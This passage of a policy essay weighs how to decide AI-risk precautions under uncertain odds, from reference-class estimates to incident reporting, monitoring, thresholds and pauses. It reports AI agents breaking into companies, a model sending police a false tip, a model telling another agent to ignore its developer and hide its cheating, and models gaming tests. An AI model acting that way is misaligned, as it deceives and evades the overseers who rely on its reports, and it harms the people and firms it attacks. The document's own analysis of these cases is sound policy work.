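| Species that met a newly intelligent species | 6.7% of them go extinct | Animals may die out for reasons that don't apply to AI |
| Inventions that seemed threatening beforehand | 3.9% chance of human extinction | No invention has ever caused human extinction |
| Existing AI systems | 0.07% | The fit to past accidents is poor |
| Other proposed threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0.005% | An asteroid doesn't pursue anyone |

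The highest of these averages is more than a thousand times the lowest. Freitas-Groff combines them in different ways and gets a chance of extinction by 2070 between 0.01% and about 17%, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. He calls the exercise rough and intends the figures as a starting point for people to adjust.

The figure for inventions depends heavily on judgment, because nobody can say objectively how many inventions seemed threatening before people had lived with them. If *n* threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, his method puts the chance for the next one at 0.5/(*n* + 1). Someone who counts ten such inventions gets 4.5%, and someone who counts eighty gets 0.6%. The count also suffers from a selection problem, because nobody would be alive to include an invention that had killed everyone.

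Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with its own favourite. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but says we can at least see which comparison someone relies on. Someone who is very worried about AI is probably thinking of what humans did to other animals, while someone who isn't may be thinking of asteroids. This helps me understand the disagreement, but I wouldn't base a budget on an average of such different numbers.

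He also estimates, by similar methods, that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources people have now, with averages of about 16–26%. By these figures, people are much more likely to lose control of a large share of the world's resources than to die out, so a budget based on extinction alone may leave out most of the risk.

A wide range of estimates can also be a reason to pay for research. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% but warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty is this wide. He thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 15%. The average is then about 1.6%, so at the invented prices the government shouldn't buy preparation. But research that could show which figure is right would let the government buy preparation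 only if the risk is 15%.

### Small chances of enormous losses

Expected value can go badly wrong when a very small probability multiplies a very large loss. Bostrom's 2009 paper *Pascal's Mugging* illustrates this. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger asks how likely Pascal thinks he is to keep his promise, then raises the reward enough to make up for the doubt. If Pascal says one chance in a trillion, the mugger need only promise a little more than a trillion times what is in the wallet. Someone who strictly follows expected value seems obliged to hand it over.

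Sceptics suspect that people who worry about AI are making the mugger's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some of the arguments for worrying to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists. If extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever be born, even a tiny chance of it would override every other use of public money.

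There are several replies, and they don't all help the same side.

- **Larger promises are less believable.** A stranger who promises a trillion wallets is less likely to deliver than one who promises two, so the expected value needn't grow with the promise. This defeats the mugger, but not a warning about AI that counts only people alive today, since their number is fixed at about eight billion. It is more of a problem for arguments that count enormous future populations.
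- **We can ignore sufficiently small probabilities.** People do this every day. But any cut-off is arbitrary, and anyone can get a danger under it by dividing the danger into enough separate routes.
- **Opposite possibilities cancel out.** Perhaps paying the mugger causes a disaster. With no evidence either way, one fantasy is as good as the other. To escape this reply, people who want precautions for AI need some reason to think their spending would reduce the risk instead of adding to it.
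- **The probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny.** Freitas-Groff says that, given his reference classes, AI risk is "not a case of Pascal's mugging". A risk of 1% is in the range that people routinely insure against.

The philosopher Richard Chappell relies on the last reply. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), he says that when other philosophers dismiss the danger, he often can't tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore a risk that isn't. He finds both positions unreasonable. Without describing how anyone would die, he argues that we should assign at least a 1% chance to superintelligence within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long. He thinks a 1% chance of such a technology within a decade is enough to call for urgent research and precautions.

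One reader of *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* objected that current language models lack abilities that human-level AI would need, so their progress isn't evidence that human-level AI is near. Also, Chappell's 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance of a catastrophe. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, the risk is 0.1%. At that risk, neither purchase in the example is justified if the loss would be 1,000, though monitoring would be worth buying if the loss would be 10,000. Chappell's argument supports looking into the danger, but the 1% alone isn't enough to decide how much to spend.

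Gowers calculates that a 0.1% reduction in the risk would save over eight million lives in expectation. This is right only if "0.1%" means a tenth of a percentage point, for example a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, a 10% risk falls to 9.99%, and the expected saving is about 800,000 lives. That is still a great many, but the saving would be smaller if the initial risk were below 10%.

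Such a project also needs to reduce the risk only very slightly to justify its cost. The best global-health charities save a life for very roughly $5,000. To match them, a $100 million project would have to save 20,000 lives, which in a world of eight billion people means lowering the probability of extinction by one in 400,000. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute Gowers is advising, readily admits that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than mathematicians could. The mathematicians' work might still easily achieve the required reduction, but nobody could ever observe whether it had. The same is true of nearly any other project that claims to reduce the risk by so little.

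Even if the overall danger is large, the chance that one project makes the difference can be tiny, so the argument for funding that project can still be a Pascal's mugging. The best answer is to judge a whole research programme by whether it makes systems measurably safer.

### Rules for unknown odds

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the probabilities, we might want a rule that doesn't use any. The best-known candidates are *precautionary principles*, which come mostly from environmental policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two versions. At the UN conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments declared that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists went further at the Wingspread conference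 in 1998 and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, a lack of proof that the danger is real doesn't justify doing nothing, but the principle doesn't set how much to spend. The Wingspread version would require AI companies to show that their systems are safe, whereas sceptics put the burden of proof on people who warn about AI.

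The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more exact version in 2006. It uses a rule called *maximin*, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is often foolish, because following it can mean giving up a large and nearly certain gain to make the worst outcome slightly less bad. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, which AI meets only in part.

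1. **Nobody can know the probabilities, or estimates are extremely insecure.** Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument supports this one. People who use their essay to oppose precautions should notice that it also helps to qualify AI for Gardiner's principle.
2. **The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee.** This is doubtful for a ban, because AI might produce new medicines and a great deal of wealth. Vermeer rejected a shutdown for a similar reason. It is easier to accept for a modest research budget, since most people would hardly notice the money.
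3. **The rejected options have unacceptable outcomes.** Extinction clearly qualifies. But a ban might have outcomes that some people find unacceptable too, such as a rival country building the technology alone.
4. **The outcomes are realistic.** Gardiner wants only credible threats to count.

Even where these conditions hold, maximin gives little support to research or monitoring. In the invented example, the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 without preparation and 1,002 with it, because the catastrophe might happen anyway. Someone who follows maximin would therefore save the 2 units. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, which makes the worst outcome less bad by paying out after the disaster. A research budget only makes the disaster less likely, and likelihood plays no part in maximin. Gardiner's principle could support a ban that reliably removes the danger, but it can't justify the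 smaller precautions that most people find easier to accept.

A rule called *minimax regret* avoids this problem. An option's regret is how much worse off we are than if we had chosen differently, and we pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A government that skips preparation is worse off by 998 if preparation would have prevented the catastrophe, while one that prepares is worse off by only 2 if preparation turns out to be useless, so it should prepare. But the rule gives the same answer at any price below 500, half of the whole loss, however unlikely the catastrophe is, so a government that applied it to every danger anyone could imagine would go bankrupt.

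Rules that ignore probability therefore need some test of which dangers to take seriously. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that we shouldn't take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe, however fanciful", and that a threat must reach some minimum of plausibility. Another philosopher, Henry Shue, calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". A concrete scenario is an obvious way to meet it, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by David Resnik that also lets people argue for plausibility from precedent, analogy or explanatory power. Agents that broke into a real company without instructions are a precedent that makes loss of control over computer networks plausible enough to prepare for, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone.

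Some philosophers doubt that a single rule can capture what careful people do. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, points to the varied precautions in navigation and argues that nobody can rank them as weaker or stronger. This argument fits AI fairly well, since monitoring a model and delaying its release are different kinds of measure and a government might want both.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a version of the precautionary principle that takes costs into account. He argues that it makes sense to take precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons, none of which requires a detailed scenario: people sometimes fail to grasp how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later,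 and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities.

He was earlier known as a critic of precaution. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he granted that people sensibly buy smoke alarms and insurance, and that even a low risk may justify regulation. He objected to stronger versions of the precautionary principle because regulation also creates risks, so a principle that forbids all risk would rule out every option. A ban on advanced AI, for example, might prevent a catastrophe but also delay a cure for cancer. Anyone who counts only the catastrophe is applying the principle selectively.

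### Keeping options open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a different reason for caution in 1974. They considered wild land that people could either preserve or develop. If people preserve it, they can develop it later, but they can't undo development. Arrow and Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more about the costs and benefits, preserving the land has extra value because it lets them use what they learn, and an ordinary calculation misses this value.

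Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 40, so starting it now has an expected value of 10. If waiting a year costs 5 and shows which outcome would occur, the owner can avoid the loss by going ahead only in the good case. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 25. The extra 15 comes from keeping the choice open. This holds even if the owner is not averse to risk and cannot describe in advance how the loss would happen.

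Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned this into a rule. When a harm can't be undone and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For AI, that means paying now for the ability to respond, even if it is never used. In the invented example, the government buys this option by spending 0.5 on monitoring, and it spends the other 20 only after a warning.

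For the argument to work, one choice must be much harder to undo than the other, and we must learn something by waiting. Building a superintelligence that escapes human control would be about as irreversible as anything could be. But delay also has irreversible effects, including the deaths of people whom the technology would have saved had it arrived sooner. In *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense because time passes, so calling a loss irreversible doesn't settle much. The important difference is how much freedom of action each choice leaves.

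It is less clear whether we would learn anything by waiting. If Barnett and colleagues are right that engineers learn to make AI safe mainly by releasing it and fixing what goes wrong, we would learn little from a pause in development, and the pause would have little option value. Research during the pause could supply some of the missing knowledge, so the argument for delay is much stronger when someone is also funding research that could show whether to end the pause.

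### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a timing problem that none of these rules removes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. The report makes no policy recommendations.

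Sceptics tend to stress the drawbacks of acting early, which are real. A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 might not be useful for governing hundreds of agents that pass messages to one another, and a government may find an established rule hard to repeal. People who fear catastrophe stress the dangers of waiting. Demanding a complete scenario before acting amounts to deciding to wait, which is reasonable only if the scenario, or some other clear sign, is likely to arrive while there is still time to act.

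Bengio and colleagues give a reason to doubt that warning will come in time. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before they release a model. A government that relies on such tests may be closer to the invented case where warning comes in time one time in ten than to the one where it comes half the time. This counts against a policy of simply watching, and against being confident that there is no danger because none has been seen.

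A government can make the dilemma less severe by paying for better evidence about the risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers from around the world agree on, asks policymakers to set up reporting by AI developers that would produce such evidence. In the invented example, raising the chance of a timely warning from one in ten to one in two is worth 192*p*. At a risk of 1%, that is about 1.9 units, nearly as much as the full cost of preparation.

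## Preparations that do not depend on one scenario

People who disagree about how AI might cause a disaster can still agree on some precautions, because many possible disasters begin in the same way and the same defences work against them. A measure needs less agreement if it is cheap, helps with several dangers and is easy to reverse. The table lists the main proposals, starting with those that need the least agreement.

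| Measure | What a supporter has to believe |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and investigations | AI systems sometimes do things nobody asked for, and engineers can learn from this |
| Safety research | Developers can't yet reliably control what their systems do |
| General resilience | Epidemics and cyberattacks will happen, with or without AI |
| Threshold commitments | Certain abilities would be dangerous, and tests can detect them in time |
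| Emergency plans for loss of control | An AI system could get away from its operators |
| Risk scenarios written by developers | The people who build a system can foresee how it might do great harm |
| Slowing or pausing development | Dangerous systems are near, extra time would make them safer, and rivals won't use it to get ahead |

### Reporting and investigating incidents

An incident report records what an AI system did, when its developer noticed and which controls failed. People can support incident reporting without having a theory of how AI could cause extinction. The Trump administration refuses to slow AI development, but in October 2026 its new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

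Companies have been slow to report incidents when the decision is left to them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two cases. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's tests, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

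Existing laws would not reliably have sped this up. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will have a 72-hour limit from the start of 2027. But all three states define a critical incident narrowly, and Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly qualified. California officials said that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

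The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether the Act covered the attack, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. GovAI adds that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation. That is a serious gap, because a company that investigates itself can choose which dates and documents to include.

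*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains a more useful definition, from voluntary guidance that American federal agencies published in October. A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets past its operator's controls, whether or not it affects outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face would count, but cases in which an outsider tricked the agent would not. The guidance also covers near-misses, from which investigators could learn which failures keep almost happening.

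A reporting deadline that starts when the company notices an incident does not speed up detection. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July, Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Better monitoring would have saved much more time than a stricter deadline.

The main drawback of reporting is legal. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what engineers knew and which safeguards failed helps prevent the next incident, but also helps anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. Aviation has partly solved this problem. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which can't punish them, and courts don't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's findings on the cause of a crash as evidence in damages suits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, one of the agencies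 behind the October guidance, isn't a regulator either and could play a similar role for AI.

OpenAI has set up its own disclosure system, in which any employee can flag a case, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but it set no fixed timetable for complex ones. A deadline would be most useful for complex cases, because the most serious incidents are likely to be complex.

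Rules for a few large developers also miss models that anyone can download. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. When somebody runs such a model on a home computer, its developer isn't monitoring it and has nothing to report, so the victims would have to report the incident.

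### Safety research

Safety research includes finding out why models misbehave, building monitors that detect misbehaviour, and learning to interpret what happens inside models. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (Science, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others asked AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety research. That is much more than most sceptics would accept, but few of them object to the research itself.

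This research is useful in many scenarios partly because the best defence depends on what kind of misalignment AI systems have. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, discusses this in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model asked to do X may cheat at X or break rules to finish it, but doesn't pretend to do X while secretly pursuing an unrelated aim Z.

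If Barak is right, developers can use AI to watch AI. If three monitors each missed 30% of violations and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only about 3% (0.3³). But if the monitors secretly shared an aim with the system they were watching, adding more of them would not help. Researchers therefore need to check repeatedly during training which situation they are in, before a model becomes good at hiding its aims.

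The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly fit Barak's description, since they were trying to score well on their tasks. A case that OpenAI disclosed in September fits it less well. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) describes an unreleased model that told an agent, without authorisation, to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal its cheating. The cheating was still for the sake of a task, but monitors are useless if other systems can persuade them to hide misbehaviour.

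Barak also expects misalignment to grow or shrink as AI systems help to build their successors, because staying exactly the same would be a remarkable coincidence. If each generation were 10% less misaligned than the last, about a third of the problem would remain after ten generations. If each were 10% more misaligned, the problem would be 2.6 times as large. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but says this "remains to be seen".

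Safety research has two drawbacks besides its cost. Making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, so the research can speed up the race it was meant to make safer. Much of the research also happens inside companies that decide what to publish. Still, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that at the end of 2026 Anthropic, one of these companies, had transferred dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and was transferring more than 100 other employees.

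### General resilience

Resilience means making society harder to damage, whatever the cause. José Luis Ricón argued for it in *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay from the GPT-3 era. He asked whether AI would still be dangerous without the parts of the usual stories that sound like science fiction, namely advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement, and persuasion beyond that of the best human con artist. He concluded that speed, memory and better planning would still make a hostile system dangerous.

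But Ricón also argues that the odds in a conflict with AI aren't fixed. A small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle, or in seventeenth-century London, could do very little. Modern society is more exposed because anyone can rent computers almost anonymously and people deal with one another through screens. People can change both of these conditions, so he suggests that resilience may be easier to achieve than alignment.

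He doesn't accept that a superintelligence's methods would be completely unforeseeable, either. People know roughly what the laws of physics allow, and an AI starting with only an internet connection would most likely hack, bribe and impersonate people. Defences against those methods work in many scenarios. But experiments in 2026 found AI more persuasive than champion debaters, so a defence that relies on people recognising deception is weaker than his essay suggests.

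Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support resilience for almost the opposite reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and think superintelligence is the wrong thing to plan for. They prefer resilience because it is useful whether or not they are right. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few organizations because that creates single points of failure.

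For cyberattacks, resilience means finding flaws and installing the repairs. Barak thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers, because it makes repairs cheap and can give a hospital the round-the-clock security staff it could never afford. But somebody still has to install the repairs. While testing its own defences, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that developers had already fixed the cause in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They released no new version at the time, so users stayed exposed for months.

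Against biological threats, Barak recommends early detection of viruses, rapid vaccine production, better protective equipment and screening of DNA orders so that suppliers notice someone trying to assemble a pathogen. Vermeer also recommended better pandemic surveillance after his extinction study. Most of these measures would help against natural epidemics too, so a health ministry can justify them without mentioning AI. But they cost money every year, and politicians tend to cut such spending when there hasn't been an epidemic for a while. They would also do little against an AI that already controls the authorities running them, as in *AI 2027*.

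### Tests tied to thresholds

A threshold commitment, such as a promise to add safeguards if a model shows a dangerous ability, requires a more specific belief, because someone has to choose which ability to test for. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, admits that such commitments are often vague and poorly justified. He defends them as early versions that companies can try out and improve. He thinks waiting for risk management as rigorous as the nuclear industry's could take decades.

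Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical designation in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it started releasing the model, although Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities.

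The threshold therefore changed who could use Astra's abilities and under what controls, but it did not stop OpenAI from finishing and selling the model. That may have been the right decision, but OpenAI made it alone, since it both wrote the threshold and judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

A company can easily take back such a promise, as Anthropic did. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that a rewrite in February dropped this commitment, so Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that a less careful company may overtake a careful one that pauses alone. But a threshold commitment matters most when it is hard to keep, which is also when a company has the strongest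 reason to revise it.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a way around the competition problem. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses some of its work and tells the other developers, who pause as well. They all resume once they have put adequate precautions in place. An agreement among rivals to pause could break competition law unless the government allows it.

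### Emergency plans for loss of control

An emergency plan sets out who does what if an AI system escapes its operators. To write one, planners have to believe that a system could escape, but they don't have to describe what it would do to humanity afterwards. The plan that Somani and colleagues at RAND outlined in 2025 covers detecting the incident, alerting people who can act, and containing the system. Alerting was the part that failed at OpenAI in June and July.

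*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades incidents by how severe and lasting they are, from a minor deviation to a permanent loss of control. It recommends that developers and their customers limit where a system is used, which tools it has and what it may do without approval. Anyone can set these limits today without knowing what goals the system has. The limits make agents less useful, because people buy them to work unsupervised.

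Money spent on early containment is likely to do much more good than money spent on last resorts. Vermeer examined three last resorts in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): shutting down the internet worldwide, disabling electronics with the pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, and using specialised AI to hunt the rogue system. He found none of them reliable, and all could do enormous damage. A government would need to be very sure of its scenario before cutting off every hospital and bank from the internet.

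Emergency plans also need testing. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

### Asking developers for the scenarios

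Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers who sign the safety and security chapter agree to identify the large-scale risks of their most advanced models and to develop scenarios for each risk. The risks they must consider include loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail but doesn't specify either.

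Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce such risks. Following the Code is one accepted way to show that they have done so. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show this by other means. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the Act's rules for these models.

This is a sensible answer to the complaint that nobody will describe the danger. Developers know their own systems best, and they can give a regulator details of a biological or cyber scenario that would be dangerous to publish. But outside critics may never see these secret scenarios, so they can't tell whether the public debate has missed a plausible one.

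The companies may also treat the exercise as paperwork. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate policy of its own. He doubts that any rule about risk reports would be hard for a willing company to game. A regulator could make gaming harder by asking the six questions from the dam example and sending back any scenario that lacks an explanation of why each defence fails.

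### Slowing and pausing

Slowing AI development requires the most agreement and costs the most, mainly because AI's benefits would arrive later.

Barak lists six activities that a "pause" might stop, including training bigger models, improving existing ones, doing any AI research, and serving the models already on sale. Stopping one would have very different effects from stopping another. If companies stopped training new models but kept selling the old ones, they might compete even harder for customers before training resumed. Barak's list partly answers Forlini's complaint that Coxon named nothing to shut down, but it also shows that a proposal for a pause has to specify which activities would stop.

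The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses "pacing the frontier" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of ability. Its post *How to pace the US frontier* quotes a July 2026 open letter that called on governments to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. People could support the letter without supporting a slowdown, because it called only for governments to become able to slow AI down.

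Dario Amodei went further in September. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his proposal:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
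3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with other countries, including China.

He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment, but he doesn't want to halt training. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* explains that he saw little point in slowing down in 2023 because models couldn't yet act coherently as agents. Researchers now have dangerous behaviour to study. This argument for slowing down now is better than most because it depends more on what present models do than on a story about future ones, though it still assumes that the research would succeed.

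Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for continued rapid development. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. David Sacks replied that companies wanting to slow down should do so without asking permission, according to the Israeli news site ynet.

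OpenAI stopped much of its development for two weeks in August after the attack on Hugging Face. It paused again in September, when a configuration error gave a research model limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws, OpenAI repaired them, and training resumed on 1 October. A pause of this kind doesn't need an extinction scenario, because there was a known fault, a list of repairs and a reason to resume.

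On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. On the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

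The essay *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify any of this, because only Anthropic knew the original start date and it alone decides when the safety work is finished. Embedded evaluators could check, but Mowshowitz writes that the labs aren't giving them the promised full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

The delay is also short relative to the pace of development. ABC News reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). If so, a year that lost six weeks to the delay would still produce as much progress as about 21 months at the old rate.

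The 14-day wait is also a mild restriction, since researchers can presumably keep using the previous model. Amodei wants Congress to require a stricter wait of 60 to 90 days from every leading developer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models 48 days later, on 9 November. If training runs followed a similar schedule, a company might finish training a model before it was allowed to use the previous one to improve it. That would slow the rapid self-improvement on which *AI 2027* depends, but it would not stop a terrorist from misusing a model already on sale.

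Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", largely because authoritarian states might get ahead. Barak worries that a pause would be hard to verify, because it is difficult to tell alignment research from research that makes models more capable, or to be sure that a data centre isn't training a model in secret. He still thinks it is important to research how to verify a pause, and that a verified pause should be an option. By early December 2026 no American federal law slowed AI development, though Lotz notes that calls for new restrictions were growing as power in Washington was about to change hands.

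### When a precaution makes another danger worse

Measures that don't depend on one scenario still compete for money and attention, and some conflict. Barak's main point is that some dangers call for tighter control of AI and others for distributing it more widely.

A model that is very good at finding flaws in software could help criminals attack hospitals, which is a reason to restrict access to it, but hospitals need the same model to find the flaws first. If, for example, criminals with the model took 30 days to turn a flaw into a working attack, a wide release would protect hospitals that could use the model to find and repair the flaw within 10 days, but would leave those that took 90 days exposed for 60. Giving hospitals the model before others would help the slower ones, so the right policy depends on who attacks, how fast, and why the repairs are late.

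The answer may be different for biology. Nobody can deliver a fix to every human body in 10 days, and an attacker also needs materials and equipment, so Barak accepts restrictions on dangerous biological questions as a way to gain time. He thinks openly available models will eventually provide the information anyway, so he wants people to use that time to build other defences.

Restricting access can also create a danger of its own. If only governments and a few companies have the best AI, journalists, courts and voters may be unable to check what they do with it. Barak sketches how this could go wrong:

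1. Terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and withdraws new models from general use.
2. The best systems then exist only inside the labs and the security services, where rumours about their powers spread.
3. China starts a secret programme in response.
4. One side comes to believe that it has a large but temporary lead, and it strikes first.

In this story, a restriction adopted against terrorism helps cause a war. Barak calls it a rough outline, and the last step needs much more explanation, since a government would have to risk nuclear retaliation. His employer also earns money by selling wide access to its models. But he describes a danger of restriction that someone thinking only about terrorism would miss.

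The second conflict is about surveillance. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Samuel Martin considers a world in which AI lets small groups make extremely destructive weapons. A government might have to monitor almost everyone to find those groups in time. Martin accepts that such monitoring could be necessary. But officials could keep extending it to other purposes until it made an oppressive government impossible to remove.

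His ratings are too uncertain to determine which danger should come first. He considers stable totalitarianism less plausible than a breakdown of society that includes the spread of such weapons, but he says the scores rest on intuition. The researchers in the 2019 survey on which his report is based reported a median confidence of only 2 out of 7 in their own estimates.

Barak suggests a compromise in which AI systems do the monitoring. They would report only what a clear specification allows, no person would read the underlying data, and strict rules would limit how long anyone kept it. This would stop a curious official from reading people's messages, but a government could still add its opponents to the specification, so the courts and the public would need to see every change. An expiry date for the system would also help, because officials who wanted to renew it would have to say which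 danger still required it.
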